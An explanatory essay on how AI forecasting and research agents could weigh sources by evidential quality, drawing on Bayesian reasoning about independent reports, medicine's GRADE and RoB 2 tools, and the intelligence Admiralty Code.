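# Teaching AI forecasters and research agents to weigh sources by evidential quality

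## What it means to weigh a source

An AI forecaster is a system that gathers evidence about a future event and estimates its probability. A research agent is a system that plans searches, reads sources, and then writes a report or carries out a study. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, and both rely on documents written by others. These can include a court filing, a clinical trial, a press release, and a blog post that repeats the press release. A careful human reader gives some of them more weight than others based on their evidential quality, meaning how strongly a piece of evidence should change a belief, given how the evidence was produced.

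Some professions have written rules for weighing sources. In medicine, GRADE rates how certain a body of evidence is, and in intelligence analysis, the Admiralty Code rates the source and the report separately. An AI system has such rules only if its builders add them or its training happens to instil them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether it gives strong evidence more weight than weak evidence, and it helps to know first where in the system any weighing could take place.

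### From query to answer

A language model's built-in knowledge ends when its training does. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and the model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Lewis and colleagues and describes the process from preparing the archive, through the query and the search, to choosing what reaches the model. It also distinguishes a pipeline, where the designer fixes the order of the steps in advance, from an agent, where the model decides as it goes whether to search, what to search for, and how often.

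A forecasting system from 2024 makes a good specimen. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built it from versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long out of date, but others still copy its plumbing. It works like this:

1. Query. GPT-4 splits the forecasting question into sub-questions and writes short search queries. For an election it might look for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls.
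2. Search. Two news services each return their top ten articles for every query.
3. Relevance filter. GPT-3.5 reads the title and first 250 words of each article and rates its relevance from 1 to 6. The system throws away anything rated 3 or lower.
4. Reading. GPT-3.5 condenses each surviving article to about 100 words. The best-performing set-up passed on fifteen summaries, the most relevant first.
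5. Answer. The forecasting model lists reasons for "no" and for "yes", rates the strength of each, and settles on a probability. The system then combines several such forecasts into one.

Step 3 decides what the model will see by rating articles from "irrelevant" to "most relevant", without considering reliability. Halawi and colleagues told the model to judge the content and not the title, to consult nothing outside the text, and to give a 1 to error messages and paywalls. Their instructions do not mention who published the article, how the reporter got the information, or whether the article was based on another one in the set. The system did keep a list of approved news sites for links in a question's background, but the sites were approved because they date their articles, which keeps later news out of the test. The model could still weigh sources in step 5, where it rates the strength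 of its reasons, but by then it has only short summaries of the articles. The instructions for writing those summaries call for details that bear on the question and do not mention where the details came from.

This design is still in use. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, treat it as representative of deployed systems and use the same six-point relevance scale. They found that fabricated articles passed the filter more easily than genuine ones, as one would expect of articles written specifically for the question. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, the search tool returns the articles "most relevant to query, ranked by score". Each result also includes a web address and a date, so the agent can notice where a story comes from.

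### On topic, and then what?

Most of these rankings rely on a similarity score. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search returns the closest matches. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) points out that standard systems rank by that similarity alone and ignore where a document comes from. A second program, called a reranker, often reorders the results, but developers usually train it on relevance labels. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for "how to treat depression" for someone who may be ill. Every page it gets back is about depression, but the set leaves out self-regulation, two pages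 repeat each other on psychotherapy, and one of those two comes from a source with no medical authority.

The score is not even a very good measure of relevance. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers such as Dragon+ and Contriever on pairs of documents built to differ in one respect. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, matched the query's exact words, repeated names, or put the relevant facts near the top. For a question about who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, they scored a text that repeated the title but never named a publisher above one that gave the answer, Ubisoft, among unrelated sentences. When several of these biases were combined, the document with the answer outscored the other less than 10% of the time.

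*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) describes a different bias that matters more for weighing sources. Eight retrievers ranked a passage higher when it mentioned an answer the model already scored as likely, even if the passage stated the wrong relation. Some of the agreement among search results may therefore come from how the retriever ranks passages rather than from the facts.

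There are at least four separate questions to ask about a document. Suppose the forecast is whether dockworkers at a port will strike before the end of the month.

The filter checks whether a document is on topic. It keeps an article about the wage talks and removes a recipe from a restaurant at the port.

Source reliability is how often a source's past reports have proved right. The idea is old. The French mathematician Cournot, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation, 2019), treated a witness's reliability as the fraction of his testimonies that turn out true. He added that an honest witness's reliability varies with the kind of fact. A local paper may be reliable on dock labour and unreliable on interest rates, so giving it a single grade could mislead.

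Information credibility is how believable one report is, whoever made it. It can differ from the reliability of the source. A good newspaper sometimes runs a story that rests on one anonymous official, and an unknown account sometimes posts a legible photograph of a signed strike notice. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separates a source's history from the quality of its current evidence in a set of invented scenarios. The history is how often the source's earlier reports matched later verification. The quality of the current evidence depends on whether the record shows the complete identifier of the thing in dispute or only part of it.

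Two reports are independent when neither copies the other and they do not share an origin. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* expresses this condition in terms of probability, with each source's report depending on the fact it is about and not on what other sources report. Zhang and colleagues use "relay" for a messenger who faithfully passes on a record without adding an observation. Five websites that carry the same wire story are relays, so together they count as one report, even if all five are accurate.

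### How far one report should move a belief

Probability theory has an exact answer to how much a report should count, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a source is right about whether a strike is coming with probability r, whichever answer is true. It reports a strike with probability r if one is coming and 1 − r if none is, so the likelihood ratio of that report is r/(1 − r). A source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, and one that is right 95% of the time has a ratio of 19. A source that flips a coin has a ratio of 1, so its reports should not change anyone's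 estimate. If two sources that are each right 80% of the time contradict each other, they multiply the odds by 4 and then by 1/4, which leaves the odds unchanged. Cournot noted that contradictory reports from equally reliable sources cancel in this way.

The condition "whichever answer is true" matters because we learn little from a source's record of predicting nearly every strike until we know how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a website predicts a strike before 95% of the strikes that happen, but also in 60% of the disputes that end peacefully. Its ratio is 0.95/0.60, or roughly 1.6.

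In the worked example, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the strike will go ahead. An outlet that is right 80% of the time reports that it will. The odds rise from 1/4 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. A second outlet, equally reliable and with its own reporters at the port, reports the same thing. The odds rise to 4, which is a probability of 80%.

But suppose the second outlet merely rewrote the first one's story. Given the first story, the rewrite would have appeared whether or not a strike was coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the right forecast is still 50%.

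A reader often can't tell whether the second outlet copied the first. With an even chance of copying, the probability of the second report, given the first, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the strike is coming and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the forecast should be 60%. The second report is still evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the reader knew it was independent.

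The general rule is to evaluate reports jointly. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which deals with proof in court, recommends this as a guard against double-counting. It also argues that when two independent witnesses tell the same strange story, their combined force can exceed the sum of the parts, because two liars are unlikely to invent the same oddity separately. Online, the same strange detail on two pages may equally be a sign that one page copied the other, so the extra force depends on whether the pages are independent. The value of one witness's testimony can also depend on another witness's credibility. In a legal case that *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) analyses, a witness called Wade gives testimony that has value only to the extent that another witness, Pelser, is not credible.

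Copies also distort how much a reader trusts the sources. When witnesses agree, it is rational to trust each of them more. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) describes a case where two witnesses report a white ball and a third reports a black one. All three are equally likely to lie at first, but once their reports are taken into account, trust is 83% in each of the first two and 76% in the third. So a reader who mistakes a rewrite for a second witness will be too sure of the claim and will trust both outlets too much.

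### Scoring the forecast

A forecast of 80% isn't right or wrong on its own, so researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues, their system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149.

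If the dockworkers do not strike, the reader who counted the copy and said 80% gets a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64, while the reader who stayed at 50% gets 0.25. If they do strike, the careless reader's penalty is only 0.04, so bad weighing can easily score better on a single question. Over many questions where the true chance is 50%, the careless reader averages 0.34 against 0.25. That gap of 0.09 is three times the distance between that 2024 system and the crowd, although it arises only on questions where a copy turns up and a reader counts it. The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

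Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It applies only to forecasts taken together. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, explain that about 30% of the events a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 0.7 will not happen. The reader who counts copies is overconfident, because he says 80% about events that happen half the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without weighing sources well. If 15% of the questions in a set end in "yes", a forecaster who answers 15% to all of them is calibrated without having read a single document. Xu and colleagues also report that few current agents explicitly adjust their probabilities for the validity of their sources.

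### Three ways for weighing to fail

A system may fail to assess a source's quality, or may assess it wrongly. The relevance filter is the clearest example of the first failure, because it doesn't check reliability at all.

A model may also estimate a source's reliability correctly but fail to use that estimate. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) distinguishes this failure from misestimating reliability. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between conflicting documents but, when the researchers asked, identified the one from Reuters as more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source.

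Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between recognizing the source with the better track record and choosing it in 13 models. They gave each model two conflicting sources, then swapped the sources' records and checked whether the model's choice changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B could name the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap shifted its choices by 0.0 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol named it every time, and the swap completely reversed its choices, a shift of 100 points. These questions have no single correct answer, so the shift measures how much a track record influences a model, not how often the model is right.

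Finally, a system may count reports that share one origin as separate pieces of evidence. Accurate ratings of outlets don't prevent this, because both outlets in the strike example deserve their 80%. Skill with track records doesn't seem to prevent it either. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by only 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, showed the reverse pattern. Its choices moved by 70.2 points when independence varied and by 6.3 when the track records were swapped.

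## How medicine grades evidence

To find out whether a treatment works, medical researchers often carry out a systematic review. They collect all the studies of the question and, where they can, pool the results into one estimate. Most of them then use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to judge how far to trust that estimate. More than 100 organisations have adopted GRADE, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews and requires GRADE in all of them.

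The rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and it applies to a body of evidence on one outcome, not to a paper, journal or author. For example, reviewers in a Cochrane review of compression stockings on long flights used one set of nine trials to judge several outcomes. They rated the evidence as high certainty for blood clots without symptoms, moderate for clots in veins near the skin, and low for swollen legs, so no single grade for the trials would have been right for all three.

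Certainty here means confidence that the estimate is close to the true effect. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, by Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, defines it more precisely as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The GRADE working group adopted this definition in 2017. Reviewers can then be sure that a drug helps at least a little but unsure that it helps enough to be worth taking.

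### Where a rating starts and what moves it

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are alike on average at the start. Evidence from randomised trials therefore starts with a rating of high. In an observational study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, and the people who get it may be healthier or richer than those who don't. This is called confounding, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of it, so observational evidence normally starts with a rating of low.

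Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons. A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two.

Risk of bias is the chance that the way a study was run distorted its result. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of back surgery for a slipped disc, where the evidence on long-term symptoms came from one trial. The trial's staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get, and the surgeon rated the results on a crude scale while knowing who had had the operation. These flaws lower the evidence's rating by two levels.

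Inconsistency means that studies give widely different answers and nobody can explain why. If reviewers find an explanation, they split the question. For example, surgery on a narrowed neck artery helps patients who have symptoms and severe narrowing, but seems to harm patients with no symptoms and mild narrowing, so reviewers give each group its own table.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the evidence and the question. The trials may have enrolled only people with diabetes when the question is about heart patients in general, or measured a laboratory value when patients care about survival.

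Imprecision comes from small numbers. In four trials with 624 children over the age of five, probiotics appeared to cut the risk of diarrhoea from antibiotics by 19%. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a 47% cut to a 21% increase.

Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors don't publish unwelcome results. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. That leaves 51 published trials, 48 of which appear positive. Even someone who read every published trial would find a success rate of 94%, although the agency judged only 51% of the registered trials positive.

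Reviewers can also raise a rating for three reasons, mostly for observational studies. One is a large effect, which confounding alone is unlikely to produce. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, reviewers consider adding one level, and if it changes the risk more than fivefold, two. Bicycle helmets cut the odds of a head injury by about 69% in observational studies, which is enough for moderate certainty.

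A dose-response pattern also strengthens the evidence. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart and circulatory problems by 33% at doses under 25 mg a day and by 119% at higher doses. Guyatt and colleagues warn that a third factor can produce the same pattern. In older studies, people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

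The remaining reason to rate up is confounding that would work against the effect. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones. The non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, which should have raised their death rates, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one. *Core GRADE 4*, part of a 2025 series that condenses GRADE to its essentials, keeps only the large effect and the dose-response pattern as reasons to rate up.

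### Rating one trial with RoB 2

To judge risk of bias, reviewers need a method for single trials. Cochrane introduced one in 2008, and *RoB 2* describes the revised tool of the same name. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, explain its five domains:

1. Randomisation. Was the order of assignment random, and could staff see it in advance? If the list hangs on a notice board, a doctor can hold a patient back until the preferred treatment comes up.
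2. Departures from the intended treatment. Did patients or carers know who was getting what, and did the trial itself change the care they gave or received?
3. Missing outcome data. Did patients drop out, perhaps because of how they were doing?
4. Measurement of the outcome. Did the people who assessed the results know who had received the treatment?
5. Selection of the reported result. Did the researchers try several measurements or analyses and publish the one they liked?

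Each domain has a set of mostly factual signalling questions. The rater answers "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and an algorithm turns the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". Missing information counts against a trial if every trial should report it, such as how many patients dropped out. But if a question is about signs of a problem and the report mentions none, the rater assumes there was no problem.

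The overall judgment is at least as severe as the rating of the worst domain. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are, and several domains with "some concerns" can add up to "high risk". Raters may overrule the algorithm at either stage if they write down why. They rate a single result rather than the whole trial. In Cochrane's example, a trial's figures for deaths at the end of treatment are at low risk of bias, while its figures for deaths two years later are at high risk.

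These ratings feed into GRADE, but not mechanically. If most of the evidence raises "some concerns", the certainty may stay where it is or fall by one level. If most is at "high risk", it falls by one or two. Guyatt and colleagues also recommend checking whether the weaker trials give a different answer from the stronger ones. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 1.0 day in those at low risk of bias and 4.4 days in those at high risk. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. Trials at high risk of bias can still give the right answer, and in trials of colostrum for premature babies the two groups agreed, so the reviewers kept them all.

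### One outcome from start to finish

The swelling result in the stockings review comes from six trials with 1,246 passengers. Passengers without stockings averaged between 6 and 9 on a ten-point swelling scale, and those with stockings scored 4.7 points lower.

| Step | Judgment | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | The measurement was not blind to who had worn stockings | Moderate |
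| Inconsistency | No concern recorded | Moderate |
| Indirectness | Nobody had validated the way the trials measured swelling | Low |
| Imprecision | No concern: the interval runs only from 4.5 to 4.9 points | Low |
| Publication bias | No concern recorded | Low |

The rating is still low despite the large effect and very narrow interval, because a narrow interval doesn't show that the measurement was sound. The finding on symptomless clots kept its high rating. The stockings cut that risk by 90%, which for low-risk passengers meant a drop from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The finding on clots near the skin dropped one level because its interval included a small increase in risk.

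In a Cochrane review, ideally two people grade each outcome independently and then settle their differences. The results go into a summary table with at most seven outcomes and notes explaining every downgrade. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) also describes a longer table, the evidence profile, with detailed reasons for each rating. The rating also affects how findings are worded. The probiotics review used "probably decreases" for the incidence of diarrhoea in children under five, where certainty was moderate, and "may decrease" for older children, where it was low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* points out that guideline panels use a separate process to turn ratings for several outcomes into a recommendation.

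### How often trained raters agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce. If two raters agree on 70% of trials and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Raters using RoB 2 agree poorly. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters assessed one result from each of 70 trials. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.16 for the overall judgment. It reached 0.45 for randomisation and fell to 0.04 for departures from the intended treatment in trials that measured the effect of being assigned to a treatment. Each assessment took 28 minutes on average.

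Detailed instructions can help raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, followed four raters through a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, the overall kappa was −0.15. The team then wrote a guide to answering the signalling questions for that review. The practice and the guide together took about 40 hours. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven. The raters had also had more practice by then, so the guide may not account for all of the improvement, and eleven trials is a small sample.

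Older studies of the 2008 tool show where raters disagree. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane reviewers' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of an outside panel. Kappa was 0.62 on whether the assignment was properly random but only 0.02 on the overall rating. Much of the disagreement came from 45 trials that the Cochrane reviewers rated "high risk" and the panel rated "unclear". *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared different reviews' ratings of the same trials. Kappa ranged from 0.82 on whether staff could foresee assignments to −0.04 on the blinding of patients and staff. Summary scores had a correlation of 0.71, which was better agreement than the other study found for overall ratings. Raters seem to agree fairly well on facts that a trial report states outright,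 but much less on how much a flaw matters.

GRADE has had less testing of this kind. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) noted in *From the Trenches* that few people had evaluated it empirically, even though much had been written about it. The trouble with RoB 2 must also affect GRADE to some extent, since one of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down starts from RoB 2 judgments.

This limits what researchers can conclude from a language model's score on these tools. In the 2020 study, trained raters agreed with each other no better than a kappa of 0.2, so a model that matched one of them at that level would look like a failure even though it did as well as another trained rater. A fair test needs to measure how well humans agree with each other on the same trials, as well as how well the model agrees with the answer key.

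### Objections, and what GRADE's developers reply

Guyatt and colleagues openly acknowledge that most steps in GRADE are judgments, even though it looks like a calculation. They describe three reviews that called a study "high risk", one after one bad mark, one after two and one after three. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever settle the matter, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They therefore recommend that reviewers state their threshold and the reason for it. This helps a reader check one review, but "low" can still mean different things in reviews by different teams.

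Core GRADE also offers flow charts and numerical cut-offs, but a reviewer still has to choose among them. For example, a reviewer might decide that high-risk studies "dominate" the evidence if they carry more than 65% of the weight in the pooled estimate, or might set the threshold at 55%.

Another complaint about GRADE is that it is too complex. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, concedes that twenty years of separate papers left users with badly organised and partly outdated guidance. His team developed Core GRADE to fix this, though the GRADE working group has not formally endorsed it. The group's own solution is the GRADE Book, which according to Cochrane is due to fully replace the old handbook, last fully updated in 2013, by the end of 2026.

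RoB 2 has drawn the same criticism. Over 19 months, Moore and other Cochrane editors saw users misapply it despite detailed guidance and webinars. *Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler tool with six core items. The rater first records what happened in the trial, then judges separately whether it matters. When four of the first five junior reviewers got one item wrong, the developers dropped it from the core list. Later testers were consistently right on the core items, but few teams have used the tool in practice so far.

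The evidence pyramid ranks evidence by study design, with systematic reviews at the top, then randomised trials, then observational studies, and case reports and expert opinion at the bottom. Some search systems now score documents in much the same way. Some critics object to ranking by design at all, and design is only a rough guide to quality. For example, Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, which would sit near the bottom of a pyramid because it had no comparison group. It found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000 patients. The evidence on this harm is of high certainty, because bowels hardly ever perforate by themselves within a given month and a comparison group would have added nothing.

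The pyramid can also make flawed trials look credible. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a critic's letter in The BMJ about the Core GRADE series, argues that people use GRADE to do this. The letter's example is breast cancer screening, where about ten trials randomised women to screening but, in the critic's view, did not properly control for the diagnosis and treatment that followed. The critic acknowledges that GRADE was not formally applied there, so the example is better evidence that people habitually trust the word "randomised" than that GRADE's procedure is faulty.

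GRADE's developers reply that study design sets only the starting point. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a newer tool for observational studies, may start those studies at high, because the tool already accounts for the lack of randomisation. But Schünemann and colleagues expect reviewers to then take off two levels for confounding in nearly every case, and know of very few exceptions. The reply is correct about the procedure, but evidence still mostly ends up ranked by design.

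### Questions without trials

A forecaster can't run a randomised trial to find out whether dockworkers will strike this month, but several GRADE practices would still help. One is to rate the evidence for a particular question instead of rating the outlet. A well-sourced article on the breakdown of wage talks may be strong evidence that the talks have failed but only indirect evidence that there will be a strike before the end of the month. Another is to consider publication bias, since reporters may cover disputes that escalate and ignore those that end quietly.

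Forecasters can also use medicine's practice of considering the direction of bias. In malaria trials of the drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking it and would have been quicker to blame it for their symptoms. The trials still found no clear increase in side effects, so the reviewers did not lower the rating of the evidence. Similarly, a port operator has an incentive to play down the threat of a strike. If the operator warns customers that one is coming, that should get more weight than the same warning from the union. The operator would rarely issue such a warning if no strike were coming, so its warning has a higher likelihood ratio.

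GRADE's starting levels don't transfer to forecasting. Under GRADE, case reports usually end at very low certainty, and most news stories are closer to case reports than to trials. A forecaster who applied the scale literally would give nearly everything the bottom grade and could no longer tell a signed strike notice from a rumour. The rules for imprecision and large effects need pooled numbers, which a single event doesn't have. The four levels also don't convert into probabilities. Low certainty doesn't mean a claim is improbable, and a forecaster has to give a number even when the evidence is poor. Anyone who adapts the system should probably also rename it, since the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* discourages modified versions.

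More fundamentally, the medical tools take for granted things that a reader of news cannot. Wang and colleagues decided at the outset to leave fraud detection out of ROBUST-RCT, and RoB 2 has no domain for it either. Cochrane's tables count studies and participants, but a reader of news has no such count to guard against mistaking copies for separate evidence. None of GRADE's reasons for changing a rating concerns whether the people behind a study have been right before, which may be most of what a reader has to go on with an anonymous official or an unfamiliar website.

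## How intelligence analysts grade sources

Intelligence analysts often work from an informant's message or an intercepted signal, with nothing like a trial report to inspect, so they judge the material largely by whether its source has been right before. Many use the Admiralty Code, which grades a report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, such as B2.

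The code comes from the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, published in the newsletter pangearesearch, dates it to 1939, while other accounts say only that it comes from the Second World War. It is now part of NATO's joint intelligence doctrine, in AJP-2.1.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
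| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter summarises the source's record. In a NATO standard from 2003, an A source was "tried and trusted", and an E source had proved unworthy of any confidence. The number applies to the individual report and depends mainly on how well that report fits with what other sources say. In older versions of the scale, a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", and a 5 meant that the report flatly contradicted earlier information.

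Raters are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately. An excellent source with an implausible story gets A5, and a known liar whose story checks out gets E1. Often one person assigns the code and a different analyst interprets it later.

### One report through the code

Suppose a clerk at the port operator tells an intelligence officer that the company has booked replacement crane drivers from Monday, which would suggest it expects the dockworkers to strike. The officer first grades the clerk on her record alone. Nine of her last twelve reports proved right, so he gives her a B. Then he sets aside who she is and compares the report with everything else he has. The company has just rented rooms near the port, which fits, but nobody else has mentioned the booking, so he grades the report 2 and sends it out as B2.

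If a shipping agent with his own contacts then reports the same booking, the number can improve to 1. The letter stays at B, because the agent's report doesn't change the record the clerk had when she reported the booking.

Now suppose the message came from a stranger. The officer has no record to go on, so the letter is F. This doesn't rank the stranger below an E source, which has a bad record. Suppose half of all new informants are right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the other half do no better than a coin flip. A newcomer is then right 70% of the time on average, so the likelihood ratio of the report is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. That should raise a forecast of 20% to 37%. The same report from an E source whose record is no better than a coin flip should leave the forecast at 20%. A program that turned the letters A to F into scores from 5 down to 0 would wrongly give the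 E source more weight than the newcomer.

People make this mistake too. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Army, Samet (1975) told officers one half of a code and asked them to estimate the other. Most treated the two halves as related. When the letter was F, this group on average thought a 6 was most likely, at 27%, but they gave a 5 a 21% chance and a 1 only a 9% chance. They therefore expected an unknown source to bring bad information much more often than good.

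Reviewers use GRADE to rate a body of studies, while analysts use the Admiralty Code to rate one source and one report. Analysts can therefore grade a tip that no trial could test. But unlike GRADE, the code has no procedure for reaching a single judgment from many pieces of evidence, such as twenty B2 reports.

### Are there really two ratings?

In practice, the letter and the number tend to match. Samet describes a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the codes on reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any rating. Of the ratings officers assigned, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74%.

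Some of this correlation is reasonable, because good sources mostly send true reports and an officer who knows nothing else about a report can only judge it by its source. But a number chosen this way adds no information to the letter, and a code given to three reports out of four barely helps an analyst choose between them. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that raters also choose B2 because it makes a report look valuable without making them look overconfident.

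In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course rated reports for which the school had a model answer. Their ratings differed from the model answer about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% on accuracy, the older name for credibility. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

Samet studied how people interpret the code. He tested 37 army captains who had nearly finished a military intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. He excluded another twelve for incoherent answers, so his results may overstate how well typical users do.

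In one task, the captains read two conflicting reports about which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

The 37 captains also estimated the probability that a report was true for each of the 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5. On average, they gave an E1 report a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report only 38%. A number rating one step worse lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, and a letter rating one step worse lowered it by about 7. The number had more influence than the letter for 33 of the captains.

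The captains disagreed widely about what the words meant. Their estimates ranged from 40% to 80% for both a "fairly reliable" source and a "possibly true" report. They agreed much more on how to rank the 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains. So they could use the code to judge fairly clearly which of two reports was better, but not how much to believe either one.

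Individual captains were also sometimes inconsistent. In about a third of cases, the report a captain had picked as more likely to be true was not the one he gave the higher probability, though some of these cases were ties. When Samet asked at the end whether they could judge the source and the information independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

### Analysts and the public

Mandel and other researchers later ran a similar test with 74 intelligence analysts, 52 of them Canadian and 22 British, and then with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes with no report attached and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such a report would be, and how likely they would be to use it. To see how much each person's answers changed, the researchers asked every question twice, except the one on trustworthiness.

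Unlike Samet's captains, these participants mostly gave the letter and the number about equal weight. The analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, but the effect was small, and they rated A3 and C1 about the same. When rating trustworthiness, however, the analysts consistently preferred the code with the better letter, even though the question was about the information and not the source. Some of the difference from Samet's results may be because his captains were considering a concrete threat, an attack on a camp.

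The results on consistency depend on the scoring. In an earlier study with 57 participants, Mandel and colleagues found that analysts were most consistent when the letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5. But their error measure favoured answers near the ends of the scale, and people tend to give such answers for matching codes. Under a new measure, both groups in the later study were most consistent on moderately mismatched codes such as A3, and so were the earlier analysts when the researchers rescored their answers. The analysts in the later study were least consistent on matching codes. However, the new measure is slightly biased against extreme answers, so it's probably too early to conclude which codes people use most consistently.

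The public's ratings followed much the same pattern as the analysts', although only 13% of the public participants had seen the scales before, compared with 62% of the analysts. Training may therefore make little difference to how people read the code. The researchers caution that an experienced analyst may have little experience with the code.

A separate experiment with 227 participants tested whether a structured method helps people draw conclusions from evidence of varying reliability and credibility. Some participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique for comparing rival explanations that several intelligence services promote. Their probabilities were no more coherent than those of participants who used no technique. Both groups adjusted their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires.

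### What is wrong with the code, and how to fix it

Irwin and Mandel argue that methods like this one hide subjective judgments instead of guiding them. The criteria are vague and have no probabilities attached. A rater who thinks "usually reliable" means right 60% of the time and a reader who thinks it means 90% can exchange B2 ratings without noticing that they disagree.

A single letter also can't show that a source's reliability varies with the subject, as Cournot pointed out. The clerk gets the same B for reports on the union's plans as for reports on the company's bookings. Samet suggested rating a regular source separately for each kind of information it provides.

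Under the 2003 wording, a report could get a 1, for confirmed, if it came from a different source than the existing information. A website that rewrites a news agency's story is a different source in the ordinary sense, so a careless rater could give the rewrite a 1. To prevent that, someone has to trace both reports to their origins, which a rater under time pressure may not do.

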